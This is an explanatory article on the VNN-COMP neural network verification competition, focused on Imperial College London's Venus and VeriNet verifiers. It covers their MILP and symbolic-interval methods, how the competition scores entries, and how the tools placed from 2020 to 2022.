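# Venus and VeriNet: Imperial College London's entries in the neural network verification competition VNN-COMP

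## What the competition tests and how to read its scores

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has been held annually since 2020. It compares verifiers, which are programs that try to prove or refute statements about neural networks. A typical statement is that no small change to a photograph will make an image classifier give a different answer. Testing can check thousands of altered photographs, but there are too many possible alterations to try them all, so verifiers aim for a mathematical proof that covers every one.

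Alessio Lomuscio's group at Imperial College London, now called the Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab (SAIL), entered two verifiers in the early competitions. Venus, by Panagiotis Kouvaros and Lomuscio, relies on mixed-integer linear programming, which handles linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. VeriNet, by Patrick Henriksen and Lomuscio, relies on symbolic interval propagation, which computes linear bounds layer by layer in terms of the network's inputs.

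### What a verifier has to prove

In neural network verification, a property is a statement that every input in a given set leads the network to an output in an allowed set. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, write it as an implication. For a network N, an input set φ and an output set ψ, if x lies in φ, then N(x) lies in ψ. The verifier must either prove this or supply a counterexample, which is an x in φ for which N(x) lies outside ψ.

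Local robustness is the most familiar case. An image classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. Take an image x that the network correctly assigns to class t, and let every pixel move by at most ε. The network is locally robust at x if

argmax N(x′) = t for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

which says that t keeps the highest score however the pixels move within that range. The VeriNet team proposed a set of such problems for 2021. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, describe three networks that classify handwritten digits, with two, four and six layers of 256 neurons. The team picked 15 images and asked about each one on each network at ε = 0.03 and again at ε = 0.05, which makes 90 problems.

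The 45 ACAS Xu networks are small and issue turn advisories to aircraft to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, 300 neurons in six layers, and five outputs, the lowest of which determines the advisory. Brix and colleagues give the example of a property requiring that, when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network never rates a strong left or a strong right turn as the worst option. This property covers a whole region of possible encounters, whereas local robustness concerns only the neighbourhood of one image.

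In the competition, an instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances that the organisers score together. For ACAS Xu, four properties apply to all 45 networks and six more apply to one network each, so the benchmark has 186 instances. When researchers first posed these problems, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The competition allows 116 seconds per instance, because the time limits in a benchmark may add up to at most six hours, and 186 limits of 116 seconds come to just under that.

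An adversarial attack, which searches for an input that the network gets wrong, can often find a counterexample quickly. But a failed attack doesn't prove that no counterexample exists, so verifiers need stronger guarantees. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a counterexample. The VAS group, as the Imperial lab used to call itself, describes both Venus and VeriNet as sound and complete.

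A complete tool is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has unlimited time, so it can easily return nothing within a two-minute limit. Brix and colleagues note that few or none of the competing tools fully account for rounding errors in computer arithmetic. A tool whose mathematics is sound may therefore still occasionally certify a false property.

These problems are hard because there are so many cases. Most networks in the competition use ReLU, a function that returns its input if positive (the neuron is "on") and zero otherwise (the neuron is "off"). Once we know which neurons are on, the network reduces to a linear function, which is easy to analyse, but 300 neurons allow up to 2^300 on-off patterns.

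Most successful tools deal with this by branch and bound. The tool first computes bounds on the network's output over the entire input set. If those bounds are too loose to settle the property, it splits the problem into cases, such as a certain neuron being on or off, and bounds each case separately. It keeps splitting until it has settled every case. Often a few splits are enough. When they are not, the number of cases grows exponentially with the depth of splitting, and the tool runs out of time.

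### From a friendly event to a ranked one

The 2020 competition had no winner. Eight teams ran their tools on their own computers, which had 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 gigabytes of memory. Brix and colleagues therefore consider the results not comparable. SAIL reported that both of its tools were "among the top-performing in several benchmarks", but there is no official ranking to check this against.

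From 2021 the organisers ran every tool themselves, on machines rented from Amazon for about three dollars an hour. They also set common file formats, ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for properties.

Teams used machines of equal cost, but the hardware could differ. In 2021 a team could choose a machine with 48 virtual processors and no graphics processor (GPU), or one with a GPU and only 8 virtual processors. Venus and VeriNet both ran without a GPU. Teams could also tune their tools to each benchmark beforehand, although the organisers encouraged benchmark authors to generate fresh random instances for the final run. The scores therefore reflect settings that each tool's developers chose, and someone who runs the same tool on a new network may well get worse results.

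### Points, percentages and the overall score

In 2021, a tool earned 10 points for a proof. It also earned 10 for a counterexample, or 1 if random tests or a simple attack could find one too. It lost 100 points for a wrong answer and none for running out of time. On each solved instance, the fastest tool gained 2 extra points and the second fastest gained 1.

The penalty for a wrong answer is so large that a tool that guessed whenever it could not solve a problem would need to be right more than ten times in eleven to raise its score.

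Some tools take several seconds to start, so the organisers measured each tool's start-up time on trivial networks and subtracted it before awarding the speed bonus. They counted any time under one second as one second and treated times within 0.2 seconds of each other as equal, so several tools could receive the top bonus on the same instance.

Bak and colleagues work through one ACAS Xu instance, in which every tool that finished proved the property:

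| Tool | Time after correction | Points |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum (Stony Brook University) | 6.4 seconds | 12 |
| Venus | 10.5 seconds | 11 |
| VeriNet | 41.1 seconds | 10 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN (a team from several US universities) | 64.8 seconds | 10 |
| Marabou (Stanford, the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and others) | timed out | 0 |

In 2021, finishing affected a tool's score far more than speed did. VeriNet took more than six times as long as nnenum and lost two points as a result, while Marabou lost twelve because it did not finish.

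The competition then converts each tool's points on a benchmark into a score, which is a percentage of the best tool's points. On all 186 ACAS Xu instances, nnenum earned the most points, 1,910, and so scored 100. VeriNet's 1,852 points gave it 97.0, Venus's 1,778 gave it 93.1, and alpha-beta-CROWN's 1,732 gave it 90.7. These scores are not success rates, since nnenum, VeriNet and alpha-beta-CROWN each solved 185 instances, with the same numbers of proofs and counterexamples. The gap of about nine percentage points between nnenum and alpha-beta-CROWN comes entirely from the speed bonus.

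A tool's overall score is the sum of its benchmark scores. In 2021, Venus entered three of the eight scored benchmarks and scored 93.1, 67.6 and 28.5, for a total of 189.2. It received no points for the five it did not enter.

The organisers also treat a negative total on a benchmark as zero. On a 2021 benchmark of digit classifiers with pooling layers, Marabou gave 34 answers that counted as right and 26 that counted as wrong, for a total of −2,260 points. The organisers recorded this as 0%, so Marabou's overall score was the same as if the team had skipped the benchmark.

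### How the rules changed

The main changes came in 2022 and 2023:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Counterexample, hard to find | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Counterexample, easy to find | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong answer | −100 | −100 | −150 |
| Bonus for fastest and second fastest | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | none |
| How the organisers settle disagreements | comparison between tools | saved counterexample | saved counterexample |

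*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes the first round of changes. Every valid counterexample earned 10 points, which made quick attacks much more valuable. In 2021, an entry named randgen proved nothing on any benchmark but found 28 counterexamples on ACAS Xu, earning 28 points that would have been 280 under the 2022 rule.

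The organisers required any tool that reported a violation to save the counterexample. If other tools disagreed, the report stood only if the counterexample was valid. The organisers penalised alpha-beta-CROWN even for a correct answer, because the competition version of its code had not saved the counterexample file.

The new rule did nothing to check proofs. If a tool falsely declares a property proved, the organisers find out only when another tool finds a counterexample. In 2022, other tools' counterexamples refuted many of the proofs claimed by CGDTest, which its developers describe as a testing algorithm, and it finished with 41 wrong answers. The organisers still credited it with 304 proofs that nobody had refuted, and it came fifth of eleven. Brix and colleagues point out that on a benchmark without counterexamples, a program that instantly answered "proved" to everything would look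 perfect.

Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) report in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* that the penalty rose to 150 points and the speed bonus was removed in 2023. A tool now gains by guessing only if it is right more than fifteen times in sixteen. Speed matters only for finishing within the time limit, so nnenum's 6.4 seconds and VeriNet's 41.1 would both earn 10 points today.

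Under these rules, a single penalty can decide the order at the top of an easy benchmark. On ACAS Xu in 2023, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 185 of the 186 instances, one more than the tool in second place, but one penalty cut its total from 1,850 points to 1,700. That gave it a benchmark score of 91.4 and fifth place out of six.

The organisers also had to decide what counts as a valid counterexample. In 2023, some of the saved counterexample files contained no network output, or one that differed from the organisers' own calculation. The organisers ignored the saved outputs, ran each saved input through the network themselves and judged the result.

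The point values have not changed since then. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, describe a split into two tracks. Benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for go into the regular track, which determines the main ranking, and the others go into an extended track. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, kept the same tracks and point values. The 2026 competition also added stricter checks on counterexamples.

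### Reading a results table

The overall score favours tools that support every benchmark. Brix and colleagues acknowledge this bias and defend it as an incentive to build tools that people can apply to new problems. That aim is reasonable, but a tool may place low either because it supports few benchmarks or because it performs poorly on them. nnenum beat every other tool on ACAS Xu in 2021 and came eighth overall. In 2022 FastBATLLNN, a University of California tool that handles only one special type of network, scored the full 100 on the one benchmark it entered and finished ninth of eleven with that 100 as its overall score. For performance on a particular kind of network, the table for that benchmark is a better guide than the overall ranking.

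A tool's percentage on a benchmark also depends on which other tools entered. In 2023 alpha-beta-CROWN was the only entrant on a benchmark of electrical power networks, where it solved 19 instances and scored 100%. On a benchmark of vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, it proved 79 instances but scored only 39.5%, because Marabou had reported proofs for all 200. After the competition, the alpha-beta-CROWN team discovered that Marabou's method was unsound on those networks. Without Marabou's entry, the same 79 proofs would have scored 100%. Counts of solved instances are a better guide than percentages, but the tables use "verified" in two ways. The "Verified" column in the tables for single benchmarks counts only proofs, while the summary table of "instances verified" counts both proofs and counterexamples.

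The wrong answers recorded for 2021 deserve particular caution because the organisers inferred them. Tools did not yet have to save counterexamples, so when two tools disagreed, it was often impossible to establish which was right. Bak and colleagues considered a majority vote and a rule they call odd-one-out, and used odd-one-out for their published benchmark scores. Under this rule, an answer counts as wrong only if one tool contradicts all the others that finished. If only two tools finished and they disagree, the instance is not scored. Bak and colleagues concede that both methods are imperfect and that the tool in the minority may have been correct.

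By this method, VeriNet had no wrong answers in 2021 and Venus had one. Judging from the point totals, the wrong answer was on a benchmark of database-indexing networks, where Venus earned 350 points for its other answers and lost 100 for this one, leaving 250. The penalty lowered its score on that benchmark from about 40% to 28.5%, even though nobody had settled the disagreement over the answer.

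## How Venus and VeriNet check a network, and how their rivals differ

Venus, VeriNet, alpha-beta-CROWN and Marabou all use branch and bound. They differ in how tight their bounds are, how long each bound takes to compute, and how they choose the next split. A single ReLU neuron with input x and output y = max(0, x) can illustrate most of these differences. Suppose the tool has already bounded x between −1 and 3. The neuron may then be on ("active") or off ("inactive"), depending on the network's input, and researchers call it unstable. If x lay between 1 and 3 instead, y would equal x and the tool would not need to split this neuron.

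### Venus

Venus turns the whole question into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, give each unstable neuron a variable d that must be 0 or 1, where 1 means active. For the example neuron the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ 3d, y ≤ x + (1 − d).

When d = 1, the constraints y ≥ x and y ≤ x force y = x, and y ≥ 0 then requires x ≥ 0. When d = 0, y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0 force y = 0, and y ≥ x then requires x ≤ 0. So the constraints describe the ReLU exactly. Venus adds constraints for the network's weights, the allowed inputs and an output that violates the property, then passes everything to Gurobi, a commercial solver. Any solution is a counterexample. If Gurobi shows that no solution exists, the property holds.

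Gurobi first lets d take any value between 0 and 1. This gives a linear program, which is much easier to solve but allows outputs that the neuron can't produce. At x = 1, for instance, d = 0.5 allows y to reach 1.5, when the true output is 1. Over the full range, y can lie anywhere in the triangle between the ReLU and the line 0.75x + 0.75. Replacing the bent function with straight-line bounds in this way is called linear relaxation. If even the relaxed problem has no solution, the proof is complete. Otherwise, Gurobi sets one d to 0, then to 1, and solves both cases.

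Many on-off combinations can never occur, and Venus uses this to reduce the number of cases. Take two neurons whose inputs are a and a − 1. If the first is inactive, a is at most 0, so a − 1 is at most −1 and the second is inactive too. That removes one of the four combinations. Venus records the dependency as a constraint, or cut, d2 ≤ d1, where d1 and d2 are 1 if the corresponding neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. In a larger network, each such dependency rules out a quarter of all combinations.

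The cut also tightens the relaxation. For example, if a ranges from −1 to 3, then a − 1 ranges from −2 to 2. Once Gurobi has set d1 = 0, the relaxed constraints still allow the second neuron to output 0.5 at a = 0, with d2 = 0.25. The cut forces both d2 and the output to 0.

Venus looks for dependencies while Gurobi is running, because fixing some neurons narrows the ranges of others and exposes new dependencies. But the search takes time, and too many cuts slow the solver. On handwritten digits, Botoeva and colleagues got the best results when they ran the search at only about one in every 4,000 to 7,000 points where outside code can intervene in Gurobi's run.

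Venus can also split the inputs before it calls Gurobi. It halves the range of one input at a time, choosing the input whose split makes the most neurons stable. This works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but an image has hundreds or thousands, so halving the range of one pixel makes few more neurons stable.

In the first version of Venus, Gurobi chose which neuron to split. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2021), in *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching*, moved that choice into Venus. Their Venus2 builds a graph of which neuron states force which others, and splits the neuron that would settle the most others. For example, if two neurons have inputs a and a − 1, the second must be inactive whenever the first is, so splitting the first gives one case that settles both and one that leaves the second open. Settled neurons need no 0/1 variable,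 so Gurobi receives simpler problems, several of which it can solve in parallel. Because the graph takes time to build, Venus2 first runs Gurobi on the original problem, and starts its own splitting only if Gurobi has explored a set number of cases (between 500 and 10,000 in the experiments) without an answer.

This design should suit small, fully connected networks with hard properties. Each linear program covers all the neurons at once, so the bounds are tight and the solver needs relatively few cases. But the program grows with the network, so each case becomes slow to solve. The 2020 version also had no dedicated search for counterexamples, and Botoeva and colleagues reported that the rival tool Neurify found them faster.

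### VeriNet

VeriNet began as a master's project at Imperial by Henriksen (2019), with Lomuscio as supervisor. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2020), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, designed it for networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers. To keep the linear program small, VeriNet leaves the hidden neurons out of it. For the example neuron, it uses two parallel lines:

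0.75x ≤ y ≤ 0.75x + 0.75.

The upper line also bounds Venus's triangle, but the lower line is looser. At x = −1 it allows y = −0.75, which no ReLU can output. The area between the lines is 3, twice that of the triangle. In return, VeriNet has to carry forward only one formula, 0.75x, and one number, the error of 0.75.

The next layer multiplies both the formula and the error by its weights. If a neuron there receives z = 1 − 2y, the formula becomes 1 − 1.5x and the error becomes −1.5, so z lies between −0.5 − 1.5x and 1 − 1.5x. For x from −1 to 3, this gives a range of −5 to 2.5, while the true range is −5 to 1. If that neuron is also unstable, it adds its own error, and the process repeats through the layers up to the output. VeriNet stores the errors from different neurons separately, so when it subtracts one class score from another, errors from the same neuron can partly cancel.

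At the output, VeriNet has linear bounds on every class score in terms of the pixels. For each wrong class t, it uses a linear-programming solver to check whether, within these bounds, any allowed image could give t at least as high a score as the correct class c. If this is impossible for every t, VeriNet has proved the property. If it is possible for some t, the solver returns an image. Because the bounds are loose, the real network may still score c above t on that image, so VeriNet runs the image through the network to check.

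If the network still classifies the image correctly, VeriNet uses it as the starting point for gradient descent. It changes the pixels step by step to shrink c's lead over t, and moves any pixel that leaves the allowed range back to the edge. If this search also fails, VeriNet splits a neuron and repeats the process for both cases.

The 2020 version split the neuron whose error loosened the relevant output bounds most. Splitting the example neuron at x = 0 removes its error, because y is then exactly x on one side and exactly 0 on the other. *DEEPSPLIT* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2021) added the indirect effect of a split, which also narrows the input ranges of later neurons and so shrinks their errors. Suppose the example neuron contributes 0.75 to the upper bound on a later neuron's input, and that bound is 3. Splitting the example neuron should then remove about a quarter of the later neuron's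 error, so VeriNet adds a quarter of the later neuron's score to the example neuron's own. VeriNet works backwards from the last hidden layer, so the later neuron's score already includes its effects on the layers after it.

DEEPSPLIT made two other changes. It computes a second set of bounds whose lower line need not be parallel to the upper one. For the example neuron, the lower bound is y ≥ x, which cuts the enclosed area from 3 to 2. In the linear program, it writes the neuron's error as 0.75σ, with σ between 0 and 1, and uses the same σ in every constraint that involves the neuron. The older version assumed the worst value in each constraint separately. According to Bak and colleagues, VeriNet's 2021 competition entry included the DEEPSPLIT method.

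Henriksen and Lomuscio switched off one change at a time on a digit classifier with two layers of 256 neurons:

| Version | Problems solved | Time | Average number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DEEPSPLIT | 75 | 32 seconds | 8,643 |
| Old linear-program encoding | 75 | 185 seconds | 82,966 |
| No indirect effect | 75 | 430 seconds | 174,040 |
| No second set of bounds | 72 | 5,568 seconds | 1,470,569 |

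The splitting rule gave the method its name, but the tighter bounds made the biggest difference.

Researchers are still looking for better ways to split. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a tool that changes the order in which it explores the cases and runs up to 24.7 times as fast as existing verifiers. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) proposes another rule for choosing the split.

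VeriNet should do well on larger image classifiers and on false properties, where a few gradient steps may find a counterexample before any splitting. It also handles the smooth, S-shaped Sigmoid and Tanh functions, but it is complete only for ReLU networks, because no finite number of splits turns a curve into straight pieces. It is likely to do worse on proofs that need many splits, because loose bounds create more cases and each case needs its own calls to the linear-programming solver.

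### alpha-beta-CROWN

Like VeriNet, alpha-beta-CROWN carries linear bounds through the network, but it works backward from the output to the inputs. For the example neuron, its upper line is again 0.75x + 0.75, and its lower line is αx, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, tune α for each neuron by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting the slopes to raise the lower bound on the output.

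Suppose a tool has to prove that y − 0.5x + 0.1 is always positive. The true minimum is 0.1, at x = 0. What the tool can prove without splitting depends on its bounds:

| Lower bound on y | Area between the bounds | Minimum it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x (the triangle in Venus) | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| y ≥ x (second set of bounds in DEEPSPLIT) | 2 | −0.4 |
| y ≥ 0.75x (parallel lines in VeriNet) | 3 | −0.15 |
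| y ≥ 0.5x (α tuned to this problem) | 4 | 0.1 |

The tuned slope gives the exact answer although it encloses the largest area. The best slope depends on what later layers do with y, and a fixed rule can't take that into account.

Splitting creates another difficulty. When the neuron is active, y equals x and the expression becomes 0.5x + 0.1. Plain bound propagation makes this substitution but doesn't enforce x ≥ 0 when it reaches the network's inputs, so it still allows x = −1 and returns −0.4. Xu and colleagues showed that a tool relying on this method alone is no longer complete, and they called a linear-programming solver where necessary to restore completeness.

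*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for that solver. It subtracts βx from the expression, where β is any non-negative number. Since x ≥ 0 in this case, the subtraction cannot raise the value, so the result is still a valid lower bound. With β = 0.5, the expression becomes 0.1 for every x, which completes the proof. The tool tunes β and α together by gradient ascent, and can stop at any time because every permitted value gives a valid bound.

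A GPU can run these calculations for many cases at once, which standard linear-programming solvers can't do. Wang and colleagues tested their method on networks that classify small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. On one network it explored an average of about 208,000 cases per problem in 118 seconds. BaBSR, an older tool that solves a linear program for each case, explored about 1,000 in 2,368 seconds. The comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues took the BaBSR times from its developers.

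This approach should work best on large image classifiers, where many quick bounds help more than a few slow ones. On small networks, the tighter bounds from a MILP solver can be worth the extra computing time, and alpha-beta-CROWN uses those too. In 2021 it called Gurobi on four benchmarks to tighten the ranges of individual neurons. By 2022, Müller and colleagues report, it had also added cutting planes, extra constraints that tighten the relaxation much as the cuts in Venus do.

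### Marabou

Marabou grew out of Reluplex, a constraint solver from 2017 that treats a neuron's input x and output y as separate variables. Reluplex first finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints, even if some neurons' outputs don't match their inputs, such as x = 1 with y = 2. It then repairs the neurons one at a time, for instance by setting y to 1, which may violate other constraints. If repairs keep failing at the same neuron, it splits the problem into that neuron's two cases.

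In the 2021 competition, Marabou first computed bounds. Some processors then solved a MILP encoding with Gurobi while the rest ran a search procedure that the team had not yet published. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu et al., 2022) probably describes this procedure, which adds up how far the neurons are from their correct outputs and tries to reduce the total to zero. With x = 1 and y = 2, the example neuron would add 1. The procedure solved 730 of 990 test problems, compared with 263 for Marabou's Reluplex procedure.

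Marabou's strength is probably its flexibility, since users can specify any linear property and it supports many kinds of layer. Large image classifiers are probably harder for it to verify, because it analyses individual neurons on CPUs. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) still lists GPU support as future work.

### What the Imperial group reported

The Imperial researchers compared Venus and VeriNet with rival tools before the first ranked competition tested them. They chose the problems and ran the rival tools themselves, so their results are best read as developers' claims.

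Botoeva and colleagues compared the first Venus with Neurify, Marabou and NSVerify, an earlier MILP tool that Lomuscio had helped to develop. They used one fully connected classifier of handwritten digits (from the MNIST dataset), one of CIFAR-10 photographs, and the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of one hour per problem:

| Problems solved | Venus | Neurify | NSVerify | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
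| MNIST (100) | 100 | 65 | 95 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 (100) | 100 | 76 | 100 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (172) | 170 | 167 | 6 | 156 |

They also reported that Venus was 21 times faster than Neurify on MNIST. This is misleading because almost all of Neurify's total time comes from 35 images on which it ran out of memory, each of which they counted as a full hour. On the images that Venus, Neurify and NSVerify all solved, Neurify was faster, averaging 0.11 seconds to Venus's 9.1, but Venus solved more problems.

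The dependency analysis also explains only part of the results. Botoeva and colleagues switched it off for ACAS Xu, where Venus relied heavily on input splitting. On the MNIST images that every version solved, it reduced the average time by about a third compared with the basic encoding. But the basic encoding failed on two images, and adding dependency analysis alone didn't solve them. Venus needed a different kind of cut for those, taken from other researchers' work.

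Henriksen and Lomuscio compared the first VeriNet mainly with Neurify. On three fully connected MNIST networks, VeriNet was around ten times faster on most of the proofs that needed splitting. It found every known counterexample in under a second, while Neurify sometimes ran for the full hour. VeriNet had to split in only one of those 453 cases, so its speed there came almost entirely from the gradient search.

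They also verified properties of a CIFAR-10 network with 56,384 ReLU neurons, to their knowledge the largest that any complete tool had handled. But the allowed changes were tiny. VeriNet proved 37 of 50 images robust to pixel changes of up to 0.2, on a scale that apparently runs from 0 to 255, and proved none robust to changes of up to 0.5.

In 2021, both teams tested their new versions on networks from the 2020 competition. On fully connected MNIST networks, Henriksen and Lomuscio reported that DEEPSPLIT was 90 times faster than the old VeriNet and 157 times faster than nnenum. They compared each tool's fastest solved problems, which may differ between tools. The gain in problems solved was smaller. DEEPSPLIT found 109 proofs and 68 counterexamples, while the best rival totals were 107 and 66. On convolutional networks, ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich and the University of Illinois, found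 251 proofs to DEEPSPLIT's 240, but only 3 counterexamples to DEEPSPLIT's 42.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio ran Venus2 on 186 ACAS Xu problems and 150 MNIST problems, and it solved all 336. nnenum came second with 293. Venus2 averaged 97 seconds per problem and nnenum averaged 237, which the paper reports as a "145%" gain. On the hardest set, a six-layer network with ε = 0.05, Venus2 solved all 25 problems, while the old VeriNet solved 8 and the original Venus solved 3. Venus2 solved only 18 of those 25 when it chose its splits at random, so the dependency rule helped. On easy problems, the extra work slowed Venus2 down. It averaged 11.3 seconds on ACAS Xu, compared with 1.8 for nnenum.

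The two 2021 papers appeared at the same conference, and each reported that its tool beat the 2020 version of the other paper's tool. Neither paper compared DEEPSPLIT and Venus2 with each other or with alpha-beta-CROWN.

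## How Venus and VeriNet placed from 2020 to 2022, and why

VeriNet came second in 2021, the first year with a ranking, and third in 2022. It entered every scored benchmark in both years, and almost all of the gap between it and the winner came from proving fewer properties rather than finding fewer counterexamples. Venus came seventh in 2021, mostly because it entered few benchmarks, and did not enter in 2022.

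### 2020: too little to compare

Eight tools took part in the first competition: Venus, VeriNet, ERAN, nnenum, OVAL (University of Oxford), NNV (Vanderbilt University), MIPVerify (MIT) and PeregriNN (University of California). Neither alpha-beta-CROWN nor Marabou took part. Brix and colleagues report that tools entered an average of three of the five benchmarks. Bak (2020) counts six tools that submitted results for ACAS Xu in *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*.

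SAIL's claim that both tools were among the top performers may well be true, but it is a modest claim with so few entrants. SAIL had also supplied three of the MNIST networks. One could check the claim against solved counts and running times, but Brix and colleagues repeat none of the 2020 report's results and cite it only as a project on Overleaf, an online editor.

Even with those figures, the teams' different computers would limit any comparison. Branch-and-bound tools can work on many cases in parallel, so the machine with 40 processors might handle up to ten times as many cases in the same time as the one with 4.

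### 2021: second place without a GPU

Bak and colleagues give these 2021 results for the top five tools and Venus:

| Place | Tool | GPU | Scored benchmarks entered | Instances solved | Wrong answers | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alpha-beta-CROWN | yes | 8 | 766 | 0 | 779.7 |
| 2 | VeriNet | no | 8 | 717 | 0 | 705.0 |
| 3 | ERAN | yes | 8 | 656 | 0 | 643.4 |
| 4 | OVAL | yes | 7 | 636 | 0 | 581.8 |
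| 5 | Marabou | no | 7 | 364 | 26 | 339.0 |
| 7 | Venus | no | 3 | 266 | 1 | 189.2 |

The counts of solved instances include those from cifar2020, an unscored benchmark that Marabou and Venus did not enter. On the eight scored benchmarks, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 576 instances and VeriNet solved 536.

VeriNet scored between 81.9 and 97.0 on all eight benchmarks and came second on five of them. It found 175 counterexamples to alpha-beta-CROWN's 177 and 542 proofs to its 589, so nearly all of the gap between them was in proofs. The organisers ranked the tools using two ways of measuring start-up time. VeriNet came second in both rankings, while ERAN and OVAL swapped places behind it.

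VeriNet scored lower on some benchmarks because it missed speed bonuses. On the digit classifiers with pooling layers, it solved 58 instances to alpha-beta-CROWN's 60, but it earned no bonuses and scored only 82.4. Across the eight benchmarks, the effect was small. VeriNet solved, on average, 91% as many instances as alpha-beta-CROWN and earned 90% of its overall score.

Marabou's overall score was almost twice that of Venus, mostly because Marabou scored on benchmarks that Venus skipped, so the gap is weak evidence of which tool was stronger. On the two benchmarks both entered, ACAS Xu and mnistfc (the fully connected MNIST digit classifiers), Marabou scored a total of 164.6 and Venus 160.7. Marabou solved seven more instances on mnistfc, while Venus solved one more on ACAS Xu and earned more speed bonuses on mnistfc. Venus entered all three benchmarks made up entirely of fully connected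 ReLU networks and skipped the other five, which included convolutional, residual, pooling or Sigmoid networks.

On the seven benchmarks that both entered, however, VeriNet scored about 623 in total and Marabou 339, so VeriNet's lead over Marabou did not depend on how many benchmarks each entered. Marabou would still have come fifth if its 26 wrong answers had counted as unsolved.

Venus solved only 47 of the 90 mnistfc instances, fewer than six other tools did, although Venus2 solved every MNIST problem in its developers' own tests. Both mnistfc and those tests used networks from the 2020 competition. Time limits may explain much of the difference. The averages that Kouvaros and Lomuscio reported imply that Venus2 needed about 200 seconds per MNIST problem, while mnistfc allowed 120 seconds on the smallest network and 300 on the other two.

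### The disputed MNIST benchmark

SAIL's *Verinet wins the Second Highest Score Award* states that VeriNet also won the mnistfc category, which the VeriNet team had proposed. In the published report, however, alpha-beta-CROWN is first in that category with 772 points and VeriNet is second with 716, or 92.7% of the winner's points.

SAIL was probably repeating what the organisers had announced. The award certificate that VNN-COMP (2021) issued to the alpha-beta-CROWN team is dated 19 July, the day the organisers presented the results. It lists five category wins, but alpha-beta-CROWN leads six scored benchmarks in the published tables. The certificate omits mnistfc, so the ranking on that benchmark seems to have changed after the presentation.

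The organisers did correct results in that period. VNN-COMP's *vnncomp2021 results*, the archive of the competition data, records that they removed the mnistfc results of RPM, a Stanford tool, because it had misread the property files. This could have changed the winner. If RPM had wrongly contradicted alpha-beta-CROWN on instances that no other tool solved, and the organisers had therefore left them unscored, removing RPM would have given alpha-beta-CROWN 12 points for each. Five such instances would be worth more than its 56-point lead.

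That is a guess, because the organisers do not say that the correction changed the winner, and neither the archive nor the published report explains the discrepancy. The slides from the July presentation, linked from Intelligent Control Lab's *2nd International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP'21)* (2021), are the most likely place to find the original order. In the final data, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 70 of the 90 instances and VeriNet solved 60, so the published order doesn't depend on speed bonuses.

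### 2022: third place with a GPU

Müller and colleagues report that alpha-beta-CROWN won again in 2022 with 1,274.9 points. MN-BaB came second with 1,017.5 and VeriNet third with 892.4. MN-BaB was a new tool from ETH Zurich that combines bound propagation on a GPU with constraints that link several neurons. Marabou entered six benchmarks and came seventh of eleven with 372.2 points. VeriNet's scores on those six benchmarks add up to 524.1.

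VeriNet's share of the winner's total fell from 90% to 70%. The benchmark results show where it lost ground. "Inputs" here means the number of network inputs that the property allows to vary:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Solved by alpha-beta-CROWN | Solved by MN-BaB | Solved by VeriNet | VeriNet's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rl-benchmarks (small controllers) | 4–8 | 296 | 296 | 296 | 99.9 |
| cifar-biasfield (altered photographs) | 16 | 70 | 37 | 70 | 98.0 |
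| reach-prob-density (physical systems) | 3–14 | 36 | 34 | 36 | 93.2 |
| mnistfc (digits) | 784 | 84 | 71 | 71 | 84.8 |
| tllverifybench (lattice networks) | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 83.3 |
| collins-rul-cnn (wear of aircraft parts) | 2–200 | 60 | 60 | 59 | 81.2 |
| sri-resnet-b (photographs) | 3,100 | 39 | 38 | 31 | 73.8 |
| sri-resnet-a (photographs) | 3,100 | 32 | 30 | 24 | 69.7 |
| cifar100-tinyimagenet-resnet (photographs) | 3,100–12,000 | 69 | 63 | 51 | 66.4 |
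| oval21 (photographs) | 3,100 | 26 | 20 | 18 | 64.9 |
| nn4sys (database systems) | 1–4 | 152 | 106 | 57 | 36.7 |
| vggnet16 (photographs) | 1–95,000 | 15 | 6 | 6 | 34.1 |
| carvana-unet (outlines of cars) | 4,300 | 39 | 19 | 3 | 6.4 |

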